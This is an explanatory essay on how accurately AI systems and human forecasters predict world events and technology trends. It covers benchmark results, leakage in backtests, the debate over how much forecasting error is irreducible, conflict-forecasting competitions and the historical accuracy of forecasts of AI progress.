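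A useful test is whether somebody who already has the price would gain by also seeing the model's forecast. The combined forecast would be

price + w × (model's forecast − price),

with w chosen to give the best score. If the model only copies the price, the difference is zero and no value of w helps. If it has found something that traders missed, a w above zero improves the forecast.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from the company Vaticinus, measured how much information models added to market prices over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The amount stayed close to zero from 2024 to 2026 and did not increase with newer models, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The superforecaster figure comes from a single round, and the study appeared a month before Cassi's July result. Even so, the study suggests that models can improve their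 Brier scores for two years without getting better at finding information that market prices don't reflect.

### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train a model directly on forecasting through reinforcement learning. The model answers each question many times, and the training program strengthens the reasoning that led to the best-scoring answers. A correct mathematical proof always deserves a reward, but a yes-or-no question has only one outcome, which is weak evidence of whether the forecast probability was good.

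Under the Brier score, smaller forecast errors take more questions to correct. For a forecast q and an outcome y of 0 or 1, the score improves fastest when the forecast moves in proportion to 2(y − q). Suppose the true chance is 70 percent and the model's forecast is 60 percent. This quantity is 0.8 after a yes and −1.2 after a no, so it averages 0.2, which is in the right direction. Its standard deviation is 0.92, more than four times the average. Averaging over about 21 similar questions reduces this noise to 0.2. Once the forecast reaches 69 percent, the average is only 0.02, and it takes about 2,100 questions to reduce the noise to that level.

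Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "will this happen before that date?". Mantic did the research once, before training, so the model had the same information throughout. On a test set from Metaculus's second-quarter 2025 tournament, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 65 to 69 percent, and it put the model slightly above Gemini 3 Pro.

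Because the research stayed fixed, the whole gain came from reducing estimation error. Mantic also trained the model without its research or its tools for describing scenarios. That version gained only 3 points and never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model had scored with them. So the research and tools together improved the score more than the training did, though the experiment didn't separate the effect of the research from that of the tools.

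The developer behind the blog Metal Ivy reports a related result in *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* (2026). When the model had a fixed research summary for each question, training improved its forecasts up to a plateau whose level depended on the length of the summaries. One would expect this if training reduces estimation error and the summary determines the irreducible error. The model improved further when it could search for itself during training, and its results on 100 questions from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament had not levelled off when the experiment ended. The trained model still did not beat the best scaffolded systems.

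There are several ways to reduce the noise. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because the logarithmic score made training less stable, perhaps because the logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for a single confident mistake. Metal Ivy's developer suggests asking when an event will happen, since a date gives more information than a yes or no. One can also reward the model for predicting a later market price, which is less random than the final outcome. That method produced quick gains on popular questions, but the gains carried over poorly to others, possibly because the model had learned to find published forecasts instead of making its own.

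### Leakage in tests on past questions

Backtesting, which means testing a system on questions that have already resolved, takes days, while a live test takes months. But information from after the forecast date can leak into a backtest. The model's training data may include the outcome, or a search may return an article published later. Instructing the model to disregard such information does not work. Metaculus's review cites a study in which the Brier scores of models given this instruction differed by 52 percent from those of models that did not have the information.

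*AIA Forecaster* shows that even a little leakage can matter. In a backtest on ForecastBench, the system scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median (lower is better). Its developers found leaks in 1.65 percent of search results. If the leaks were evenly spread, a system that reads 60 results per question would see at least one leak on 63 percent of questions. Many leaks are probably harmless, but if they revealed the answer to only 3 percent of the questions, that could account for the system's lead.

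Another study's claim to match human crowds depended on applying Platt scaling to its model's forecasts but not to the crowd's. On 177 past Metaculus questions, the model scored 0.0999 before scaling and 0.0934 after, while the crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). Other researchers tested a different set of questions and did not find that the model had an advantage.

Training data can also leak information about test outcomes. Mantic trained its model on questions from August 2024 to December 2025 and tested it on questions from the second quarter of 2025. Mantic made sure the model had not seen the test questions themselves, but it could have learned facts from later training outcomes that helped it answer them. Metal Ivy's developer trained only on questions that had resolved before the test questions opened, and also built a copy of the internet limited to each question's date, using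 old versions of Wikipedia pages and archived websites.

Live tests avoid these problems because nobody knows the outcomes when the systems answer. Epoch AI makes this point about ForecastBench, and it also applies to FutureEval, so the near-ties of 2026 are much better evidence than the earlier claims of parity from backtests.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim that AI has caught up. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticisms of ForecastBench are specific.

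The human scores are fixed, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) notes that they come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Normally superforecasters discuss questions and revise their answers, and a randomised trial by the Good Judgment Project found that teams consistently beat individuals. People may also have improved since 2024 because they can now use AI. In an experiment with 991 participants, access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24 to 28 percent.

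The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The frozen scores also favour people in one respect, since, as a reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025) objected, it compares the median of many superforecasters with a single model. FutureEval partly addresses Good Judgment's objection, because its professionals make new forecasts each season and the gap has nearly closed there too. But Metaculus takes the median of those forecasts, which is different from having a team argue about a question and update its answer.

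Another objection is that AI developers get many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a respondent who expected that one system would eventually pass the human mark by chance. If 20 systems each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did. Independent luck is a poor explanation for 17 systems passing the mark on dataset questions at the same time. But the systems answer similar questions, so the same outcomes may have helped all of them.

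Good Judgment also suspects that the best AI systems rely on market prices. It cites a Financial Times test in which an AI forecaster predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system only matched the market, and its explanations referred to market-based trackers. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while the market put it in the low 90s and the AI below 90.

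The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast is as weak a test here as in elections, and a forecast of 100 percent beats one of 92 percent by only about 0.006 in Brier score. Using a market price is also sensible when one exists. The objection matters most for questions that no market covers, where a system that depends on prices would have none to use.

The remaining dispute is about ForecastBench's choice of questions. Good Judgment argues that sports, weather and finance suit machines because they come with plenty of data, and that many of ForecastBench's market questions are in these areas, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Clients usually ask about new situations with little data. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that most questions resolved so far have short time horizons, so it is still unclear how accurate AI is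 when forecasting years ahead.

People write FutureEval's questions, which cover politics, law and geopolitics as well as economics. Its results by question type partly fit the objection. In spring 2026 the bots scored 3.5 points above the professionals on the 21 questions with numeric answers and 2.5 points below them on the 63 yes-or-no questions, but there were too few questions to settle the matter.

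De Neufville used to think that judgement gave people a lasting advantage on questions with little data. He now thinks that people often use judgement because the full analysis would take too long. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board for one Metaculus Cup question, and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. If so, some questions seem to lack data only because no human forecaster has had time to collect it.

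## How much room is left above the best forecasters of world events

By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as professional forecasters on world events a few months ahead. AI systems will level off close to current human accuracy if most of the remaining error is irreducible, but they could go well past it if better reasoning or obtainable information could remove much of that error. Nobody has measured how much of the error is irreducible for world events, so both sides of the argument reason from other cases.

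### The case for a nearby ceiling

Daniel Reeves expects AI to become slightly better than the best human forecasters in the next couple of years, but not much better, though he allows that an actual superintelligence might be different. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he writes that most predictions are "about as hard as predicting next month's weather". Reeves co-authored the 2010 study that compared betting markets with a win-loss formula. He and his colleagues ran it because the excitement about prediction markets annoyed them. A 2007 Wall Street Journal article had said that a president could soon have a crystal ball for questions such as how a settlement in Iraq would affect oil prices. The markets beat simple formulas for sports and films, but only narrowly.

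Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that machines far outperform people at chess because chess rewards speed, which matters little in most real tasks. In many other areas, including persuasion and forecasting, they expect a high irreducible error, with human performance already "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools.

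Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction is hard to test because they do not say how large a lead for AI would be meaningful. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human faults such as poor calibration. They also compare AI with teams, whereas Metaculus compares it with the median of professionals who forecast separately. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, treats the prediction as already falsified or soon to be. But a near-tie with professionals is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

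Their argument about speed is weaker. If a language model can do a week of research in half an hour, as de Neufville estimates, it can use information that people never have time to read. This would lower the irreducible error even if the model reasoned no better than a person.

Reeves shares the prediction but doesn't think it generalizes to AI in other areas. Scott Alexander had written on Astral Codex Ten that forecasting is a great test case. He suggested that if AI levels off at the human level there, it may do the same in research and persuasion, and that the answer should be clear within two years. Reeves expects AI to become far better than people at most things, with forecasting as an exception. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that nobody can be better at than anybody else because it involves no skill.

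### What a gain over 50 percent measures

In his August 2026 reply to Reeves, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70 percent. He argues that sports are a poor guide to world events because leagues work to keep games close. Even a game between the best and worst teams might have 90–10 odds, while the chance that the United States will bomb Canada next month is below 1 percent.

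He backs this up with Brier scores. Football betting markets beat a constant forecast of 50 percent by 0.04. On Metaculus, where most of the questions are geopolitical, the professionals beat it by 0.13. Their improvement is about three times as large as the betting markets', which would be impossible if the sports result were a general limit.

This shows that the sports figure does not carry over to geopolitics, but it doesn't show that any room remains above the professionals. In football, 50 percent is a serious baseline, since the home team wins only 58 percent of the time and always saying so scores 0.244. Many questions about world events ask whether something will change by a certain date, and usually it does not. Someone who knew only how often such questions resolve yes could beat 50 percent easily. The professionals' score on Alexander's figures is 0.12, and their lead depends heavily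 on that share:

| Share of questions that resolve yes | Score for always stating that share | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 35 percent | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 25 percent | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 14 percent | 0.12 | None |

Alexander does not give the share for the Metaculus questions, but it is probably well above 14 percent, because question writers look for events that could go either way. The professionals' real lead is therefore probably somewhere between the extremes.

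Even a large lead over a good baseline would not show how much room is left for improvement. Suppose half the questions are about events with a 1 percent chance and the other half are true coin flips. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart scores 0.13, almost as good as the professionals, and nobody could do better. Now suppose forecasters say 14 or 86 percent on every question and are well calibrated, but the answer to each one is in an obscure public document. They score 0.12, and a better researcher could score zero. Both sets of forecasts beat a constant forecast of 50 percent by nearly the same amount, but only the second can be improved.

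Alexander makes part of this point, writing that if the 2010 result applied to geopolitics, markets would be somewhat better than other methods at predicting whether the United States will bomb Iran this year, but the improvement would be small compared with the gain from knowing that the country is Iran and not Canada. A fair comparison of the two fields would require knowing how far the professionals beat a simple rule based on the history of each kind of event. Alexander also asked the coding agent Claude Code to repeat the 2010 comparison with recent sports bets on Polymarket and Kalshi. It reported almost the same small gap as in 2010, despite far more trading, but he could not follow its reasoning and does not vouch for the result.

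### Three guesses at the limit

Alexander then tries to estimate how good a forecaster could be, using a scale on which GPT-4 and the average person score about 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He puts the best AI forecaster at 30 and professionals at 35. Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, gets 40 to 50. He makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, about how far the best possible AI could be ahead of the best people:

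- as far as markets were ahead of simple formulas in 2010;
- as far as Samotsvety is ahead of ordinary professionals;
- as far as chess programs are ahead of human champions, which he measures by the handicap a program can now give and still win, about 2.4 pawns and rising.

He converts each anchor into a forecast for an event that will happen, when the market stands at 50 percent. The best possible AI would on average forecast 54, 56 or 62 percent, depending on the anchor.

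These figures sound smaller than they are. Suppose the AI is calibrated, and that on many questions where the market says 50 percent, its own forecasts f also average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of s. Events to which it gives a probability f happen a fraction f of the time. Its average forecast for the events that do happen is therefore the average of f² divided by the average of f:

(0.25 + s²)/0.5 = 0.5 + 2s².

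An average of 54 percent means s² is 0.02 and s is 0.14. When the market is at 50 percent, such an AI would typically forecast about 64 or 36 percent, and its forecasts would be right on average. Its Brier score on these questions would be 0.25 − s², which is 0.02 better than the market's score of 0.25.

| Anchor | Limit on Alexander's scale | Average forecast for events that happen | Typical move from 50 percent | Gain in Brier score |
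|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets over formulas | 56 | 54 percent | 14 points | 0.02 |
| Samotsvety over professionals | 65 | 56 percent | 17 points | 0.03 |
| Chess programs over champions | 85 | 62 percent | 24 points | 0.06 |

For comparison, the football markets' whole lead over a forecaster who knows only about home advantage was about 0.03.

The first anchor hardly contradicts Reeves. A fall in the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.23 reduces the RMSE by 4 percent, which is within the 3 to 6 percent that Reeves and his colleagues found in 2010 and that he calls "pretty razor thin". Alexander finds the same gain exciting, because when he checks a prediction market he usually already knows that the answer is somewhere between 55 and 75 percent and wants to know where. Both think AI can get ahead of people, but they disagree about whether a lead of this size matters. Reeves would be clearly wrong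 only if the limit were near the third anchor and AI came close to it within the next couple of years.

The other two anchors depend on Samotsvety's score. Alexander's 50 comes from the team's own track record page, which he describes as something of an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested that 40 would be more realistic. A score of 50 puts the team 15 points ahead of the professionals, and a second step of that size leads to 65. If the score is 40, the lead is only 5 points and the second step ends at 45, below the first anchor. The chess anchor adds three times the lead to the team's score, which gives 95 with a score of 50 and 55 with a score of 40. Alexander's 85 falls between them.

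Alexander calls several points on the scale guesses from "napkin math" and says that AI increasingly supplied the inputs. The scale is also logarithmic, so equal distances on it don't represent equal improvements, and adding or multiplying those distances is questionable.

Another problem with the chess comparison is that chess involves no luck. Both players see the whole board, and no dice or hidden cards affect the result, so the whole gap between a champion and perfect play is the equivalent of estimation error. Some of Alexander's draft readers objected that chess is unusually easy for AI to learn, because a program can play itself millions of times. He answers that he is asking how close people come to the best possible play, not how easily an AI could get there. But the size of human mistakes in a game without luck cannot show how much of the error in forecasting comes from mistakes.

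Trading profits offer a more direct, though anecdotal, sign that forecasters still leave public information unused. The founder of one AI forecasting startup told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A trader could do this without extraordinary foresight. If he correctly estimated a 60 percent chance whenever the market price implied 50 percent, and always staked the share of his money that maximized its growth rate, he would need about 540 successive bets, ignoring fees. However, the founder said he could not do it again because his system had already taken the easy profits. Founders whose systems lost money are also less likely to talk about it. At most, the story shows that many small markets were mispriced, and the best forecasters may not have been trading in them.

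### Does agreement between methods prove a limit?

People and AI systems with very different methods now get similar scores, which could mean that all of them are close to the limit. Sociologists saw a clear case of such agreement in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports how 160 teams scored on six outcomes: school grades, perseverance ("grit"), eviction, material hardship, a parent's layoff and a parent's job training.

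Even with thousands of variables for each family, the best entries reached an R² of only about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only somewhat better than the organisers' model, which used just four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the same or a similar outcome at age nine. Many entries were worse than that model.

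The teams used many different methods but made very similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. All the teams predicted outcomes fairly well for most families and badly for the same few, and combining the entries barely improved accuracy.

This agreement is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems. Suppose each team's prediction differs from the best possible one by a mistake that all teams share, with variance S, and a mistake of its own, with variance V. The average squared gap between two teams is then 2V, because the shared mistake cancels out. Each team's expected error is

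irreducible error + S + V.

Agreement therefore shows that V is small, but not how large S is. All 160 teams learned from the same 2,121 families, so if those families were unusual in some way, every method would have learned the same false pattern. Pollsters have the same problem when all their polls miss the same voters. AI systems and professional forecasters also read much of the same news.

In follow-up interviews with 40 of the families, Lundberg and colleagues looked for what the data had missed. Bella's father died after the last survey, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. One boy's landlord built a gym in the basement so that he could pursue his interest in fitness. The researchers found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because the missing cause was different in almost every case. They expect predictions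 from surveys of this kind to have low accuracy, except perhaps at very short lead times, such as a day, or for outcomes whose past value is a good guide to the next one. Many questions about world events belong to the second group, which is one reason to be careful about applying the result to them.

Yan and Rahal attribute the reducible error in such a study to three sources: imperfect model fit, badly measured inputs, and badly measured outcomes. Grades are an example of an outcome that may be measured badly, because the children in the Fragile Families data reported their own. If reporting mistakes added a quarter as much variance as the true differences in grades, a perfect prediction of the true grades would reach an R² of only 0.8. Yan and Rahal also point out that new sources of data, such as administrative records and children's essays about their lives, have begun to make some life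 outcomes much more predictable.

Newer data are not always more informative. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* (April 2026) reports an attempt to predict how long individuals live from basic social and demographic facts. The best model, a weighted combination of several algorithms, had an R² of 0.013, hardly better than predicting the average age at death for everyone. Those facts therefore contain little information about when a person will die. A forecaster with medical records would have different information and so a different limit on accuracy.

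If nobody can know when a forecaster has reached the ceiling, as Yan and Rahal argue, then Narayanan and Kapoor cannot know that people are already near it. But that doesn't support Alexander either, since a limit that nobody can locate might still be close. Researchers can, however, add a new kind of information and see whether the error falls. In a similar test, AI weather models cut errors by 5 to 15 percent using the same starting states as physics-based models. Among world events, researchers have tried adding new information most systematically for war.

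### Forecasting wars

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run the Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which forecasts deaths in armed conflicts, and have organised two public competitions. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes the first, in which 15 teams used data up to August 2020 to predict how the number of deaths would change between October 2020 and March 2021. The teams made forecasts for whole countries and for small squares of the map of Africa, using news text, internet searches and the record of past violence.

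Whether the models beat a forecast of no change depends on the score. On average squared error, every country-level model beat the organisers' benchmark model. On the second score, which added a penalty for getting the direction wrong to the size of each miss, forecasting no change beat every country-level model. The two scores can disagree because escalation is rare. If a country has an 80 percent chance of no change next month and a 20 percent chance of 100 more deaths, forecasting a rise of 20 has an average squared error of 1,600, and forecasting no change has one of 2,000. But the forecast of a rise misses by 32 deaths on average, and the forecast of no change misses by 20.

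The organisers also combined all the entries into one forecast, which was better than the average entry and almost as good as the best one. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) report in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that models that captured how conflicts recur over time and cluster in space did particularly well, even with few variables. They take the competition as proof that the data contain some signal about changes months ahead, though they expect a ceiling because conflicts are "inherently uncertain". In November 2020, fighting between Ethiopia's government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front killed more than 1,300 people, and this one conflict strongly affected the models' errors.

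In the second competition, teams from 13 research institutions forecast death tolls for July 2024 to June 2025. They had to give probabilities for a full range of possible tolls, because a government may care less about an average of 10 deaths than about a small chance of 1,000. The organisers included a benchmark called Conflictology. According to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), the country version takes a country's death tolls from the past 12 months and treats each as equally likely for every month being forecast. If two of those 12 months had more than 100 deaths, the forecast chance of more than 100 is 2 in 12.

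PRIO reported that, as of February 2025, this benchmark led the rankings for both countries and smaller areas. A model from David Randahl and Johan Vegelius was close behind in the country ranking. One team had built its own entry on the same idea as the benchmark before the organisers adopted it. The rankings covered only the first part of the forecast period, and a few large wars probably influenced them strongly.

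Like a football team's win-loss record, a country's last 12 death tolls indirectly reflect underlying factors, such as the strength of an army or the depth of a grievance. The competition is therefore good evidence that richer public data added little to the recent history of violence when forecasting several months ahead. It is weaker evidence of a limit on accuracy, because the models had no access to what governments and armed groups were planning. Many conflict deaths also go uncounted or disputed, so part of the error comes from the outcome data, as Yan and Rahal's framework would suggest.

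### Decisions that nobody has made or revealed

Unlike the weather, world events often depend on plans that leaders hide. When a forecaster is asked whether one country will attack another, the leader may not have decided yet. In that case nobody knows the decision, including the leader, but a good forecaster may still see which choice the pressures on the leader favor, perhaps better than the leader does. If the leader has decided in secret, a few officials know the answer, and the irreducible error is close to zero for them and high for everyone else.

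More data can help in the second situation, but people, unlike storms, can change their behavior in response to being watched. Suppose a government has a 30 percent chance of attacking, so an outsider's irreducible error is 0.21. Satellite images show troop movements in two thirds of the cases where it will attack and one seventh of the cases where it won't. A forecaster with the images would predict an attack with 67 percent probability after seeing movements and 14 percent otherwise, which would reduce the error to 0.15. But if the government learns this and bluffs by moving troops just as often when it won't attack, the images become useless and the error returns to 0.21.

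Secrets limit how accurate any forecaster, human or AI, can be when working from public information. Part of the irreducible error that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the randomness of events comes from information that somebody has and will not share. An intelligence agency with access to some of that information could do better than the best public forecaster, even if its analysts were no smarter.

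Whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 depends partly on laws that politicians have not yet thought of and on how voters will react to them. This weakens Alexander's suggestion that a supergenius who understood AI and economics could know almost everything about the answer, apart from "boring exceptions" such as an asteroid strike.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of war or famine may lead people to prevent it, whereas a rain forecast has no effect on the rain. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments already use ViEWS forecasts for planning. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with the ViEWS team on insurance that would pay out automatically when an index passes a set level, to cover food crises caused by conflict.

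Automatic payments triggered by a forecast can make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose a region has a 40 percent risk of a food crisis without aid and a 10 percent risk with it, and that aid arrives whenever the published forecast is 30 percent or more. A forecast of 40 percent brings aid, which lowers the risk to 10 percent, while a forecast of 10 percent brings no aid and leaves the risk at 40 percent. No published forecast can match the risk that results from it. The forecaster gets the best expected Brier score, 0.13, by forecasting exactly 30 percent, which brings the aid. Of that score, 0.04 comes from the gap between the forecast and the 10 percent risk, which no data can remove.

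If aid grows gradually with the forecast, there can be a forecast that matches the risk after the aid arrives. Suppose the risk without aid is 45 percent, and each point of forecast risk brings enough aid to lower the true risk by half a point. A forecast of 30 percent then lowers the risk by 15 points, to 30 percent. To find that number, the forecaster has to predict how people will respond to the forecast as well as how the crisis will develop.

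Successful warnings also distort the data used to train later models. If a warning brings aid and no crisis follows, the data show danger signs without a crisis, and a model trained on these data will give such signs less weight. Forecasters could publish the risk if nobody acted, but they could check those forecasts only in places where nobody did. The ViEWS team would find it hard to identify those places, because governments rarely tell the team how they use its forecasts.

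## Forecasts of technology and other changes years ahead

Most conflict forecasts extend only months ahead, but people planning a power station have to estimate costs ten or twenty years ahead. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives a formula for how much each extra year of past prices improves the accuracy of forecasts for steadily falling costs.

### The value of a longer record

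Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many industries show similar but slower progress. The cost of solar panels, plastics or hard drives tends to fall by a similar percentage each year, though some years are better than others. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of such a cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Later years do not undo the shock, so a bad year raises the expected cost in every year that follows.

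A forecaster with m yearly changes on record takes their average as the drift and extends it t years ahead. If one year's shock has variance K², the t shocks still to come add tK² to the error variance. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with variance K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in every future year, so it adds t²K²/m. The total is

error variance = K² × (t + t²/m).

Here t is the irreducible error for anyone who has only the price record, and t²/m is the estimation error. The table gives the total in units of K².

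| Years ahead | 5 years of data | 20 years of data | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 | 20 |

For a forecast five years ahead, increasing the data from 5 to 20 years removes 3.75 units, and any further data could remove at most another 1.25. Longer records matter far more for distant forecasts, because an error in the estimated drift builds up each year.

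A better estimate of the drift requires a longer record, not more frequent prices. The average yearly change depends only on the first and last prices, since the prices in between cancel out. Monthly prices over the same 20 years would give a better estimate of K but the same estimate of the drift.

### How the formula did on real technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they used only the data up to that year, estimated the drift from the latest five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

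Forecast errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts. They shrank as the researchers lengthened the record from 4 years to 16. If rates of progress changed often, the older years would have made the forecasts worse. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for a record longer than 16 years.

However, the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to persistent shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When they allow for this, the figures for five years ahead rise from 10, 6.25 and 5 to about 16, 11 and 9. Matching the errors requires much more persistence than the average they measured in the individual price series. Most of those series are too short to measure persistence well, so the cause of the errors is less certain than their size. Building persistence into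 the forecasts improved accuracy by only a few percent.

The 13 technologies dropped from the test include crude oil, gasoline, sugar, corn and nuclear power, whose cost rose. The choice of which to drop relied on each technology's full record, which forecasters at the time did not have. The test therefore measures errors only for technologies that later improved. Someone betting on nuclear power in its early years could not have known that it would not improve, and for decades expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

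Solar panel prices fell by an average of about 10 percent a year over 33 years. Extending that trend from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt gives a forecast of about $0.15 in 2030, with a 5 percent chance that panels will be no cheaper than in 2013. The typical error on that forecast is a factor of 2.8, and knowing the underlying rate of decline exactly would reduce it only to 2.3.

Other kinds of data might lower this limit, and Farmer and Lafond expect that records of production, research spending and patents would help. But they cite an earlier comparison on nearly the same technologies in which the two most accurate methods, forecasting from cumulative production and forecasting from time alone, performed about equally well.

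### From trends to dates

Many questions about technology concern when something will happen. A price trend can be used to forecast when the price will cross some level, but a moderate error in the price becomes a large error in the date. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival to solar panels that cost a third as much in 2013 and never gets cheaper. If solar prices follow their trend, solar becomes cheaper than the rival around 2024. By their formula, the typical error in the solar price after 11 years equals nearly eight years of average progress, so the crossing could easily come in the late 2010s or the early 2030s.

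There is no such series for a scientific breakthrough or the first deployment of a machine. Until the event happens, the record contains only years in which it did not. Fifty such years fit an annual chance close to zero, but they do not rule out an annual chance of 5 percent, which would produce a run that long about 8 percent of the time. The chance of the event over the next decade would be almost zero in the first case and about 40 percent in the second.

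People who forecast specific events a year ahead have a mixed record. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 59 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2024 and counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. That is a respectable record for unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, but counts of hits and misses don't show whether the forecasters were suitably confident.

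### AI milestones and what happened

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict AI scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, and other tests. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the results were in the far upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible. In the contest's second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

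In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
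| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

If the superforecasters' probabilities had been right and the four outcomes independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000. But faster progress in AI generally would raise all four scores, so the misses in the table are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

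The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions resolved so far, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change.

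Forecasts did better when they looked only one year ahead and started from recent scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress, with the results at the end of 2025.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is human level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
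| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2 percent (24 with OpenAI's o3) | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55 percent (72 with o3) | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5 percent | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35 percent | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

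### Missing data or wrong assumptions?

The benchmark scores were public, so little of the forecasting error came from missing data. Most of it came from assumptions about the trend, which were wrong in opposite ways. On Cybench, many of the people who explained their forecasts had not extended the trend. They expected the test to stay hard, or thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

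Extending the trend gave the wrong forecast for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the best score rose from 0 percent in 2020 to 5 percent in 2024, which led many people to expect years of slow progress. That December, o3 scored above 75 percent. A longer record of the slow years would only have made forecasters more confident in that forecast. Farmer and Lafond's formula assumes a constant drift, but the drift changed in this case.

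Old data did matter for the revenue forecast. The $4.7 billion starting figure relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true total that December was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. In proportional terms, the old data therefore account for about half of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing by a factor of about 4.8 instead of the forecast 3.4.

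The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the forecaster's knowledge. The seven Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize. When only one had a recognised solution, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. The median expert gave a probability of about 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) required the AI to work independently, and its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

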